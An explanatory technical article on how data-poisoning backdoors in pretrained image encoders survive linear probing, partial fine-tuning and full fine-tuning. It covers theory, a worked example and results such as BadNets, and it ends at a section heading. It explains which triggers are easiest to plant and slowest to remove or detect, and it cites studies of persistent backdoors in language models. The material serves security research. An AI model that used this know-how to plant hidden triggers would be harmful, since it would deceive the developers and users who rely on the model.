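# Why poisoned pretrained features carry over to new tasks: linear probing and full fine-tuning compared

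## Pretrained networks, two ways to adapt them, and two places for poison

Transfer learning means taking a neural network trained for one purpose and adapting it to another. Developers first pretrain the network on a large, general dataset (the pretraining data), then adapt it using a much smaller dataset made for the new task (the target data). Image recognition has worked this way for more than a decade because few developers have enough labelled images or computing power to train a large network from scratch.

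This arrangement creates a security risk. Large datasets come mostly from the web, and nobody inspects every item in them, which makes data poisoning possible. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker may poison the pretraining data or the target data, and the developer may adapt the network by changing almost none of it or all of it. How much of the poison's effect reaches the finished system depends on both choices.

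Most of what follows uses a single example. A developer wants software that recognises 40 kinds of traffic sign from a car's camera, and has 2,000 labelled photographs of signs. The developer downloads a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a varied collection of 14 million images, and adapts it to the signs.

### The encoder and the head

The network divides into two parts. The encoder is every layer except the last. It turns an image x into a list of numbers, φ(x), and these numbers are the image's features. The head is the last layer, and it does something very simple: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols,

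f(x) = w · φ(x).

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form with different letters. For 40 signs, the head has 40 lists of weights, w₁ to w₄₀. Each list gives a score, and the model predicts the sign with the highest score.

The encoder is much larger than the head. A "Base"-size Vision Transformer, a common image network, has about 86 million weights in its encoder and outputs 768 features per image. A head for 40 signs needs 40 × 768 = 30,720 weights. Nearly everything the network carries over from pretraining is therefore in the encoder.

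Pretraining comes in two main kinds. In supervised pretraining every image has a label, and training adjusts the encoder together with a temporary head until the predictions match the labels. The developer then discards this head because its outputs correspond to the pretraining classes, such as dogs and teapots, and the new task has different ones, such as stop signs.

Contrastive pretraining needs no such labels. SimCLR, a well-known method, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. CLIP, another widely used model, does the same with images and their captions instead of two copies. Here too, part of the network is discarded after pretraining. SimCLR trains a small "projection head" on top of the encoder, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) follows the usual practice of taking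 the features from just before that head.

An attacker who poisons supervised pretraining can tie a pattern to a particular label, but replacing the old head removes the output for that label. Any effect of the poison on the traffic-sign classifier must therefore come through the encoder's weights.

### Which weights each method changes

Linear probing keeps the encoder exactly as it arrived and trains only a new head on the target data. Full fine-tuning also begins with the pretrained encoder and a new head, usually a random one, but then updates every weight in both. Writing φ₀ for the encoder as downloaded, and summing over the labelled photographs (xᵢ, yᵢ):

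- Linear probing: choose w to minimise Σ loss(w · φ₀(xᵢ), yᵢ).
- Full fine-tuning: choose w and φ to minimise Σ loss(w · φ(xᵢ), yᵢ), starting from φ₀.

As Kumar and colleagues point out, full fine-tuning minimises the same loss as training from scratch. Only the starting point differs.

Partial fine-tuning falls between linear probing and full fine-tuning. The developer might retrain only the last few layers, or only the encoder's bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its output), which is called BitFit. The best-known variant, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 12,288 in total, about 2% as many. LoRA still changes the features because the added matrices alter the encoder's output. Only linear probing guarantees that the features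 stay frozen.

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, carefully tuning each method's settings. All runs started from the same Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The weight counts exclude the head, which every method trains.

| Method | What training changes | Weights trained besides the head | Average accuracy |
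|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Head | 0 | 61.9% |
| Partial fine-tuning (BitFit) | Head and bias terms | 0.1 million | 75.6% |
| Partial fine-tuning (LoRA) | Head and small added matrices | 0.55 million | 76.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 85.8 million | 70.0% |

### Why developers choose one or another

Linear probing takes little compute because the encoder never changes. The developer can run each photograph through it once, store the features, and train the head on them. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) describes this procedure. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) reports probing about 600 pretrained encoders in roughly a day on a single graphics processor, and most of that time was spent downloading weights and extracting features. Full fine-tuning has to run the whole encoder forwards and backwards on every pass through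 the data, and it produces a new copy of 86 million weights for each task. Some users' devices lack the memory for this, so they can train only the last few layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build their analysis in *Secure Transfer Learning* around these users.

The older evidence favours full fine-tuning on accuracy. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 datasets. Full fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on fixed features in 179 of the 192 combinations, generally by more on the larger datasets. Encoders have improved a great deal since then, and in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) a linear probe on a frozen encoder reaches 89.3% on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class benchmark.

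The averages in the table also don't show that the better method depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, Mai and colleagues got 78.1% from linear probing and only 62.4% from full fine-tuning. On a task about locating a shape within an image, linear probing got 16.2% and full fine-tuning 68.5%. Their explanation is that the pretrained features already suit everyday objects, so updating 86 million weights on 1,000 pictures risks overfitting, whereas the location task needs features the encoder did not yet have. LoRA did better than either method on both tasks (85.7% and 86.6%), which partly explains its popularity. Medical imaging can resemble the location task. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing used the fewest resources of all the methods but also scored the lowest, with an AUC of 59.5%, where guessing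 gives 50%.

The common rule of thumb to use linear probing when labelled data are scarce has some support but does not always hold. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports around 92–93% from linear probing with 10 to 20 images per class. But on *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite images, fine-tuned models kept more of their performance than linear probes did when the training data were cut to 30% of their full size.

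The methods also differ on inputs unlike the target data, such as signs under snow when all the photographs come from summer. Across ten datasets that test this, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar inputs (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%). A developer with 2,000 photographs of signs could justify any of these methods, and attackers usually cannot know which one the developer will pick.

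### Two places for poison

Pretraining poison consists of poisoned examples in the pretraining data. In the running example, the attacker plants doctored pictures among the 14 million, and the developer's photographs of signs are clean. With target-data poison, the encoder is clean and some of the developer's 2,000 photographs are doctored. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in their survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. Zhang and colleagues add the case of an attacker who poisons both datasets with the same pattern, which could happen if the developer gets the network and the photographs from one dishonest supplier.

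An encoder can also be poisoned without poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues include as attackers a provider who builds malicious behaviour into the encoder during training, and a third party who retrains a clean encoder to misbehave and uploads it to a public site. These attackers are stronger than one who only contributes images, because they control the training and can shape the encoder so that the behaviour survives adaptation. An experiment in which the attacker controls training is therefore weak evidence about attackers who only contribute images.

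The poisoning rate, the share of a training set that is poisoned, is also not enough to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes. A rate of 1% means 20 images in the set of sign photographs but 140,000 in ImageNet-21K. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. The success of the attacks changed, with no consistent trend.

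### Three aims

The most studied aim in this setting is to plant a backdoor, a learned link between a trigger and a behaviour the attacker chooses. The attacker picks a pattern as the trigger, such as a small yellow sticker, and poisons the training data so that the network behaves normally unless the trigger appears in an input. In a well-known example from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the network classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to poison the training data and later add the trigger to an input.

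An attacker may instead want the network to misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign. The attacker alters only the training data, so the input needs no trigger or other change. In the common "clean-label" setting, the attacker can't control the labels, so the altered pictures must appear correctly labelled.

The last aim is to lower the network's accuracy overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. It is the easiest of the three to notice because ordinary testing reveals it, whereas a network with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

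### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack works, but papers define it differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of test inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Zhang and colleagues use the same definition but exclude inputs that already belong to that class. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts with the images that the network classifies correctly and measures the share that it assigns to any wrong class once the trigger is added. Attacks on one chosen input use no trigger, and their success rate is the share of repeated trials in which the network misclassifies that input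 as the attacker intended.

These differences can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the sticker makes the classifier give every stickered sign a random wrong label. The attack then succeeds 100% of the time by the definition in Salman and colleagues, but only about 2.6% of the time by the definition in Zhang and colleagues, because only one of the 39 possible wrong labels is the one the attacker wanted. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data often does not know what labels the later task will have, so it is natural to count any wrong answer in that case. That count needs a control, though, because a sticker that hides part of a sign will cause some errors even in a clean network.

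### Conflicting vocabulary

Anyone who goes on to the original papers should watch the words "transfer learning" and "fine-tuning". For Gu and colleagues, transfer learning covers both refining a network's weights and replacing its last few layers. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues it means a frozen encoder with a new linear head, and they use "fine tune" for training that head. Salman and colleagues speak of "fixed-feature" and "full-network" fine-tuning. In Kumar and colleagues, "fine-tuning" on its own means updating everything. The sentence "the backdoor survives fine-tuning" can thus report that it survived the mildest form of adaptation or the most thorough. ("Targeted" has a similar problem: it can describe an attack on one chosen input or a backdoor that forces one chosen label.)

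From here on, linear probing means training only the head, full fine-tuning means updating every weight, and partial fine-tuning means anything in between, even where the original paper used different terms. "Adaptation" covers all three.

### The question in two parts

Write T(x) for the image x with the trigger added. The trigger shift is the resulting change in the features, φ(T(x)) − φ(x), and it changes the score for sign c by

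w_c · (φ(T(x)) − φ(x)).

A backdoor in the finished classifier therefore works only if the encoder φ responds to the sticker and the head w converts that response into a wrong answer. Both methods replace w, but linear probing keeps φ, while full fine-tuning may change it.

If the encoder is poisoned and the photographs of signs are clean, what effect of the poison remains after linear probing, and what remains after full fine-tuning? If instead only the photographs are poisoned, what can the model learn from the poison when training changes only the head, and what more can it learn when training changes every weight?

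## What theory says clean training can and cannot change

Suppose the attacker has poisoned the pretraining data, but the developer's 2,000 photographs of signs are clean and none contains the sticker. Training on these photographs may still weaken the backdoor, depending on which weights the training can change. For linear models, this effect can be worked out exactly.

### Weights that clean data never move

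Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Take the simplest classifier, a single list of weights w that multiplies the input directly to give a score w · x. With the logistic loss, a common choice for two classes, the gradient for a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is

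(σ(w · xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket is a single number, the error on that example, so the gradient is a multiple of the input xᵢ. Squared error gives a different number in the bracket, but the gradient is still a multiple of xᵢ.

Salman and colleagues use this fact to explain why a planted bias might survive transfer learning. Every training step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the total change, after any number of steps, is a sum of such multiples. It lies in the span of the target data, which means all the directions that one can build by adding and scaling the training inputs. Now take a direction v that is orthogonal to every training input, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. The total change has no component along v, and therefore

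w_after · v = w_before · v.

If pretraining poison made the classifier very sensitive to v, clean training of any length leaves that sensitivity unchanged.

Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The developer's 2,000 photographs span at most 2,000 dimensions of that space, so training on them cannot change a linear classifier's weights in at least 148,528 dimensions.

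This argument only partly applies to a real sticker. Photographs of signs contain some yellow, and the pixels the sticker would cover vary between photographs. The sticker's pattern therefore lies partly inside the span and partly outside it, and clean training can change the response to the part inside. The argument also leaves out the new head. Salman and colleagues' linear classifier continues training from its old weights, whereas the developer discards the old head. Analyzing that case requires a model with at least two layers.

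### An encoder and a head, both linear

Kumar and colleagues analyse such a model. Its score is w · Bx, where the matrix B is the encoder and turns d input numbers into k features. (For a sense of scale, they suggest 10,000 input numbers, 100 features, and training data that span 5,000 dimensions.) With squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

2 Σ (w · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) w xᵢᵀ.

Every term in this gradient ends in a training input, so multiplying the gradient by a direction u that is orthogonal to all the training inputs gives zero. Bu, the features that the encoder produces for u, therefore stays fixed throughout training. Full fine-tuning can update every weight in B, but the encoder produces the same features for such directions as it did when the developer downloaded it. Training does change the head and the features for directions in the target data.

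Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Their subject was accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and their main theorem gives a lower bound on the error there. In slightly simplified notation, at every moment of full fine-tuning,

√error ≥ √s · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(a, a²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

Here w* is the true rule that links inputs to outputs, and ε is the distance between the pretrained encoder and an ideal one. The misalignment between the starting head and the ideal head is a, which is usually large for a random head. The angle between the directions that the pretrained encoder uses and the directions missing from the target data is θ, and s measures how far the unfamiliar inputs extend in their weakest direction. With a good pretrained encoder (small ε) and a random head, the right-hand side is typically above zero. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the bound holds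 at every point in training.

The proof relies on the head and the encoder changing together under gradient training in full fine-tuning. The features cannot change in unseen directions, so the model can do well there only if the head comes close to the ideal head. But a large change to the head also changes how the encoder handles the training inputs, which causes errors on those inputs. Linear probing avoids this problem because the encoder stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, the error of linear probing on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On familiar inputs, they prove that full fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can repair them.

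The averages from their experiments with deep networks agree with both results. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85.1%, against 82.9% for linear probing) but less accurate on shifted ones (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifted datasets, and the two exceptions were built to copy the original dataset as closely as possible. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

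These results matter for poison because a photograph with a sticker on it is also an unfamiliar input. In Kumar and colleagues' setting, the encoder has useful features for unseen directions, but full fine-tuning uses them less well because the head no longer matches them. If the encoder instead has a harmful response to an unseen direction, the same mismatch should weaken the attack. Linear probing would preserve both the useful features and the harmful response. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it assumes good features and bounds an average error, but a small enough example can be solved completely.

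### A worked example

Let each input consist of two numbers, content and trigger. A clean stop sign is (1, 0) with the label +1, and a clean speed-limit sign is (−1, 0) with the label −1. Adding the sticker changes the second number from 0 to 1. The poisoned encoder is

B = [[1, 3], [0, 1]],

which gives an input (c, t) the features (c + 3t, t). The 3 is the work of the poison: the sticker moves feature 1 three times as far as the content of a stop sign does. An unpoisoned encoder would have a 0 in that place. Because the encoder is linear, the trigger shift is the same for every input, and it equals the second column of B, (3, 1).

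In linear probing, the clean signs have the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a head that starts at zero can only move along (1, 0). It settles at w = (1, 0), which fits both signs perfectly. When the sticker is added to the speed-limit sign, the input (−1, 1) has the features (2, 1). Its score is +2 instead of −1, so the classifier labels it a stop sign. The new head contains nothing about stickers, only the correct lesson that feature 1 indicates content. The error comes from the encoder, which raises feature 1 from −1 to 2 when the sticker is present.

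For full fine-tuning, write b for the top-left entry of B, which starts at 1. With infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the two weights that matter change at the rates

dw₁/dt ∝ (1 − w₁b) b and db/dt ∝ (1 − w₁b) w₁.

So b² − w₁² never changes. This is a small case of the link between layers that Kumar and colleagues use in their proof. The difference starts at 1, and training stops when w₁b = 1, so at the end w₁⁴ + w₁² = 1, which gives w₁ = 0.786 and b = 1.272. The trigger column is still (3, 1), because every clean input has a zero in the trigger position. For the speed-limit sign with the sticker, feature 1 is now −1.272 + 3 = 1.728, and the score is 0.786 × 1.728, or about +1.36.

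The prediction is still wrong after full fine-tuning, but by less, because the sticker adds 2.36 to the score instead of 3. Full fine-tuning does not change the trigger column. It weakens the backdoor indirectly, by increasing the encoder's response to real content. A smaller head weight on feature 1 is then enough, and that smaller weight also reduces the sticker's contribution. With a weaker poison that added 1.2 instead of 3 after linear probing, the same sign would score +0.2 after linear probing and −0.06 after full fine-tuning, so only the probed classifier would get it wrong.

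How much full fine-tuning helps depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new task. If b starts at 0.5, the encoder responds only weakly to the difference between the two signs. Linear probing has to compensate with w₁ = 2, so the sticker adds 6 to the score. Full fine-tuning strengthens the encoder's response instead and ends at w₁ = 0.94, so the sticker adds 2.8.

The effect of full fine-tuning also depends on the head it starts from. Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing first and full fine-tuning second, which gave them the best average accuracy on both familiar images (85.7%) and shifted ones (68.9%). In the example, linear probing already brings the loss on clean signs to zero. The gradient is then zero, so full fine-tuning changes nothing. The poisoned feature remains intact, and the sign with the sticker stays at +2.

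Changing the trigger column or the target data changes the outcome. In the table below, "some with the trigger" means half the signs of each kind carry the sticker and all of them have correct labels. The correct score is −1, and any positive score is a misclassification.

| Trigger column of B | Target data | Score of (−1, 1) after linear probing | Score of (−1, 1) after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
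| (3, 1) | Clean | +2 | +1.36 |
| (0, 1) | Clean | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | Some with the trigger | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 0) | Some with the trigger | +0.36 | −1 |

When the column is (0, 1), the sticker moves only feature 2. No clean sign ever has a nonzero feature 2, so a head that starts at zero keeps a zero weight there and the sticker has no effect. (A head that starts at random keeps its random weight on feature 2, and the sticker then produces a small, arbitrary change.)

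When the target data contain correctly labelled signs with stickers, linear probing can find the head w = (1, −3). Feature 2 detects the sticker, and the weight of −3 subtracts what the sticker adds to feature 1. This only works because the encoder represents the sticker separately in feature 2. With the column (3, 0), a sticker changes the features in the same way as a large amount of content, so no head can tell them apart. Linear probing can at best shrink w₁ to 0.18, which leaves the speed-limit sign with the sticker at +0.36, still on the wrong side. Full fine-tuning can remove the poison from the encoder itself. The target data now include the trigger direction, so the gradient for the trigger column is no longer zero, and training drives the 3 down to 0. Salman and colleagues tried this remedy on real networks and found that it worked fully only when they updated every layer.

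### When a poison passes through a new head

The example suggests a general condition. Write Δ for the trigger shift, and w_y and w_c for the head's weights for the correct sign and some other sign. Adding the trigger makes c outscore y when

(w_c − w_y) · Δ > (w_y − w_c) · φ(x).

The right-hand side is the correct sign's lead before the trigger was added. The left-hand side is how far the trigger shifts the scores toward the wrong sign, and it is large only if the trigger moves the features along directions that the head uses to separate the two signs. A poison therefore still works with a new head when it moves features that the new task needs, regardless of the label the attacker originally chose.

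An attacker who poisons only the pretraining data, without knowing the new task, can therefore hope to cause errors, but which errors occur depends on the developer's labels. If the two labels in the worked example are swapped, linear probing gives w = (−1, 0), and the same encoder and sticker push every input towards the opposite label.

The developer's real network is also less likely to escape the trigger completely than the (0, 1) row suggests. The encoder outputs 768 features, and 2,000 photographs can easily span all of those dimensions. If they do, every trigger shift overlaps to some degree with the directions that the target data cover.

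### How slowly weight decay erases the rest

Most training programs add weight decay, which multiplies every trainable weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. It applies to all directions, including those missing from the target data, so in principle it breaks the span argument. With learning rate η and decay λ, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks over T steps by the factor

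(1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

For a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 0.0005 and 10,000 steps, the factor is 0.95, so the poisoned response would keep 95% of its strength. With batches of 64, that many steps would be 320 passes through the developer's 2,000 photographs. Halving the response would take about 139,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up the shrinking. Salman and colleagues trained with a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective learning rate about ten times as large. The factor for 10,000 steps is then about 0.61. In the worked example, that would shrink the trigger column from (3, 1) to about (1.8, 0.6), still enough to flip the speed-limit sign. In linear probing, the decay doesn't apply to the encoder.

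The same arithmetic applies to directions that are rare in the target data but not absent. In a linear model with squared error, if the clean data vary along a direction with variance s², and that direction carries no information about the label, clean training multiplies the weight along it by roughly (1 − ηs²)ᵀ. A variance of 0.0005 therefore erases a poisoned response as slowly as the weight decay above. A variance of 0.05 would leave less than 1% of the response after the same 10,000 steps, so clean training does remove poison along directions in which the target data vary enough.

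Some developers replace ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, with a penalty that pulls them towards their pretrained values. This pull is zero for a weight that has not moved, so it does not help against poison in an unseen direction.

### The angle between two gradients

The span argument tracks the trigger's own contribution to the score. An attack can still fail when that contribution is intact, because the input with the trigger also has content, and clean training may strengthen the response to that content. A different calculation covers the combined effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define a backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the planted behaviour on inputs with the trigger. Let G_clean be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data and G_backdoor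 the gradient of the backdoor loss. After one clean training step with learning rate η,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_backdoor · G_clean).

If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, their dot product is positive and the clean step lowers the backdoor loss, so the developer's own training reinforces the backdoor. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the clean step weakens the backdoor. At exactly 90 degrees, the step has no effect on it, to a first approximation.

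For example, a single-layer classifier might have a weight of 0.5 on content and 1.2 on the trigger. The speed-limit sign with the sticker then scores −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, close to the attacker's target of +1. Clean signs score only ±0.5, short of their targets of ±1, so training on them still changes the weights. With half the squared error as the loss, G_clean is (−0.5, 0) and G_backdoor is (0.3, −0.3). Their dot product is −0.15, so clean training raises the backdoor loss. Once the content weight reaches 1, the sign with the sticker scores only 0.2. The trigger weight is still 1.2, as the span argument requires, but the content weight now nearly cancels it.

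Zhan and colleagues tested the rule on backdoored language models that write software. They measured attack success as the share of 100 triggered inputs for which the model issued the planted command. Three models of different sizes began at 100%. The component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.079, −0.121 and −0.135, and the attack success rates after clean fine-tuning were 20%, 8% and 7%, respectively. The negative signs agree with the rule, and so does the lower attack success at more negative values, although three different models are weak evidence for that trend.

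In a more controlled comparison, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and held either the gradient component or the initial backdoor loss within a narrow range. Variants with a more favourable gradient component generally kept more of the backdoor. Starting strength also mattered a great deal. With the gradient component near zero, the weakest backdoors ended at 23% and the strongest at up to 95%. They acknowledge that this separates the two factors only approximately.

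*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two triggers in a language model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. For one trigger, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20, and attack success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. For the other, the cosine was 0.60, and attack success stayed at 100%. This supports the general idea that closer gradients make a backdoor more durable, but it fits poorly with the exact rule, because a cosine of 0.20 is positive and clean training should therefore have strengthened the first backdoor too.

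The mismatch has at least two likely causes. Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last internal layer, whereas the rule concerns gradients with respect to the weights. The rule also describes only one small step. Both gradients change direction as the weights change, so the angle between them at the start may differ from the angle a thousand steps later.

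### How strongly the model learns the trigger in the first place

If strong backdoors last longer, it matters what makes them strong. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that a more conspicuous trigger in the poisoned examples produces a stronger backdoor only up to a point.

They study linear classifiers trained on two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, where the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. The attacker takes a fraction of the examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each, and gives them the other class's label. At test time the trigger has a fixed strength, just as a sticker on a real sign has a fixed size. For squared error, the weight that the classifier ends up placing on the trigger direction is approximately

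Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive constants that do not depend on α. This expression rises while α is small, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls towards zero. With a very strong trigger in training, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples using only a tiny weight on the trigger, and a tiny weight multiplied by an ordinary sticker does little. Accuracy on clean inputs, meanwhile, rises with α. Poisoned examples carry one class's content and the other class's label, so they distort the classifier's response to content, and the distortion fades once the trigger alone is enough to explain their labels.

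The theory also implies that a trigger of a given strength does the most damage along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the clean examples limit the size of the weight least there.

Flynn and colleagues saw all three patterns in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to separate two classes of small images with 5% of the training set poisoned. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers and assume the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, which they consider typical of small-patch triggers.

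The theory concerns training on data that contain the poison and does not directly cover clean training afterwards. Combined with the earlier arithmetic, though, it implies that a backdoor is easiest to plant where later clean training works most slowly, in directions along which clean data hardly vary. The easiest directions for planting and the slowest for removal need not match exactly, because planting depends on variation in the pretraining data and removal on variation in the target data. A backdoor triggered by a sticker that is rare in both datasets would be easy to plant and slow to remove.

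Such a backdoor is also hard to notice. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that if clean data have no component along a direction, a linear model poisoned in that direction makes the same predictions on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. Tests on clean data therefore cannot detect the backdoor, for the same reason that training on clean data cannot remove it. In their analysis, a single poisoned example is enough to plant the backdoor, though they did not study whether a filter would catch that example first.

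### Where the argument weakens in real networks

Part of the span argument still holds in deep networks. If the first layer multiplies the whole input by a matrix, the gradient for that matrix is built from the training inputs, so training cannot change the matrix's response to directions outside their span. But image networks rarely have such a first layer. A Vision Transformer typically cuts a photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and sends every square through the same weights. Each square has 768 numbers, and the developer's 2,000 photographs contain 392,000 squares, more than enough to span all 768 dimensions. A sticker in a corner therefore passes through weights that clean training can move in every direction. Clean training also changes the later layers, which process whatever signal the sticker produces in the first layer.

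Kumar and colleagues' measurements show that a real network can depart considerably from the linear picture. They fine-tuned a network on photographs of some kinds of animal and measured how far the features moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for those kinds and 0.0167 for related kinds missing from the fine-tuning data. Features moved less for the unfamiliar kinds, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far. This does not directly test what happens to a trigger, because photographs of brown bears are not orthogonal to photographs of black bears. It does show that full fine-tuning can substantially change features for kinds of image missing from the target data.

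A version of the span argument still applies if the weights stay close to their pretrained values θ₀. The network's output is then approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where f₀ is the pretrained network and g(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to all its weights. This is a linear model again, with g(x) in the role of the input. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove a bound on the error of this approximation when training includes a penalty for moving away from θ₀. The bound loosens as training goes on, and ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty does not always stay close enough for the approximation to hold.

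Where it does hold, clean training moves the weights only within the span of the gradients g(xᵢ) of the target examples. The developer's encoder has about 86 million weights, while 2,000 photographs with 40 scores each supply at most 80,000 such gradients, so over 99.9% of the dimensions stay fixed. This helps the attacker only if the trigger's effect depends on the fixed dimensions. A training step on a clean photograph x changes the output for another photograph x′ in proportion to g(x) · g(x′). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula of this kind, taken from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, to calculate how training on one prompt alters a language model's response to another. A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker still mostly shows a stop sign, so its gradient overlaps heavily with those of clean stop signs, and clean training changes its score. The trigger's contribution,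 f(T(x)) − f(x), changes only to the extent that the sticker alters that overlap. The backdoor survives intact if the sticker's part of the gradient is orthogonal to every clean gradient, and it weakens or strengthens otherwise.

Full fine-tuning can also learn features that the pretrained network lacked, which neither the linear model nor this approximation captures. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a case where this happens. Their network has one hidden layer, whose units output zero when their input is negative. Pretraining has supplied all but one of the features that the new task needs, and the network has a spare unit with very small weights. If the head trains much faster than the hidden layer, the spare unit learns the missing feature while the pretrained features barely change. A unit's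 weights change direction at a rate inversely proportional to the square of their size, so a unit with weights a hundred times smaller changes direction ten thousand times faster.

Here the pretrained features survive even though the target data may cover every direction. They have nonzero gradients, but the spare unit fits the target data before they change much. Boursier and Flammarion were concerned with useful features, but a poisoned feature in the same position would presumably survive too. They find that the pretrained features can change substantially when all layers train at the same rate. Linear probing beforehand does not fully prevent this, because the head's weights compensate for the missing feature and become wrong once the network begins to learn it. In the worked example, linear probing left nothing for full fine-tuning to correct, so the poison remained. When a new task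 needs features the encoder lacks, linear probing leaves an error that full fine-tuning can reduce by changing the encoder, which may disturb the poison.

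## Experiments with poisoned or biased pretraining data

In the linear models, a backdoor planted during pretraining stays in the encoder at full strength under linear probing and usually weakens under full fine-tuning. Experiments can test whether real networks behave the same way, and one of the earliest used traffic signs.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues began with a network that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They poisoned its American training data by putting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on some of the signs. In one version, they gave each sign with the square a random wrong label. The network trained on that version classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

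They then acted as a developer who downloads the network to recognise Swedish signs, divided into five groups. They froze the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. This is partial fine-tuning, since linear probing would retrain only one layer. For comparison, they adapted an unpoisoned American network in the same way.

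| American network | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The square lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, presumably because it hides part of the sign, and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 points of the larger drop. It carried over, but its effect was far weaker than in the American network, where the square made almost every answer wrong.

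The network's internal activity suggests why. In the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only when the square was present. These neurons still responded to squares on Swedish signs, as expected with those layers frozen. But the layers that had turned this response into a wrong answer had been replaced, and the new ones were trained without any squares. In the worked example, a trigger with its own feature has only a small, arbitrary effect on a randomly initialized head, and something similar may have happened here. Accuracy fell unevenly, by 22 points on mandatory signs and 8 on prohibitory ones.

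The larger drop in the paper's abstract, 25%, comes from a version in which the researchers also edited the weights to amplify the trigger neurons. The experiment with poisoned data alone shows that a backdoor can survive the replacement of several layers. It did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether updating the convolutional layers would have removed what remained of the backdoor.

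### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

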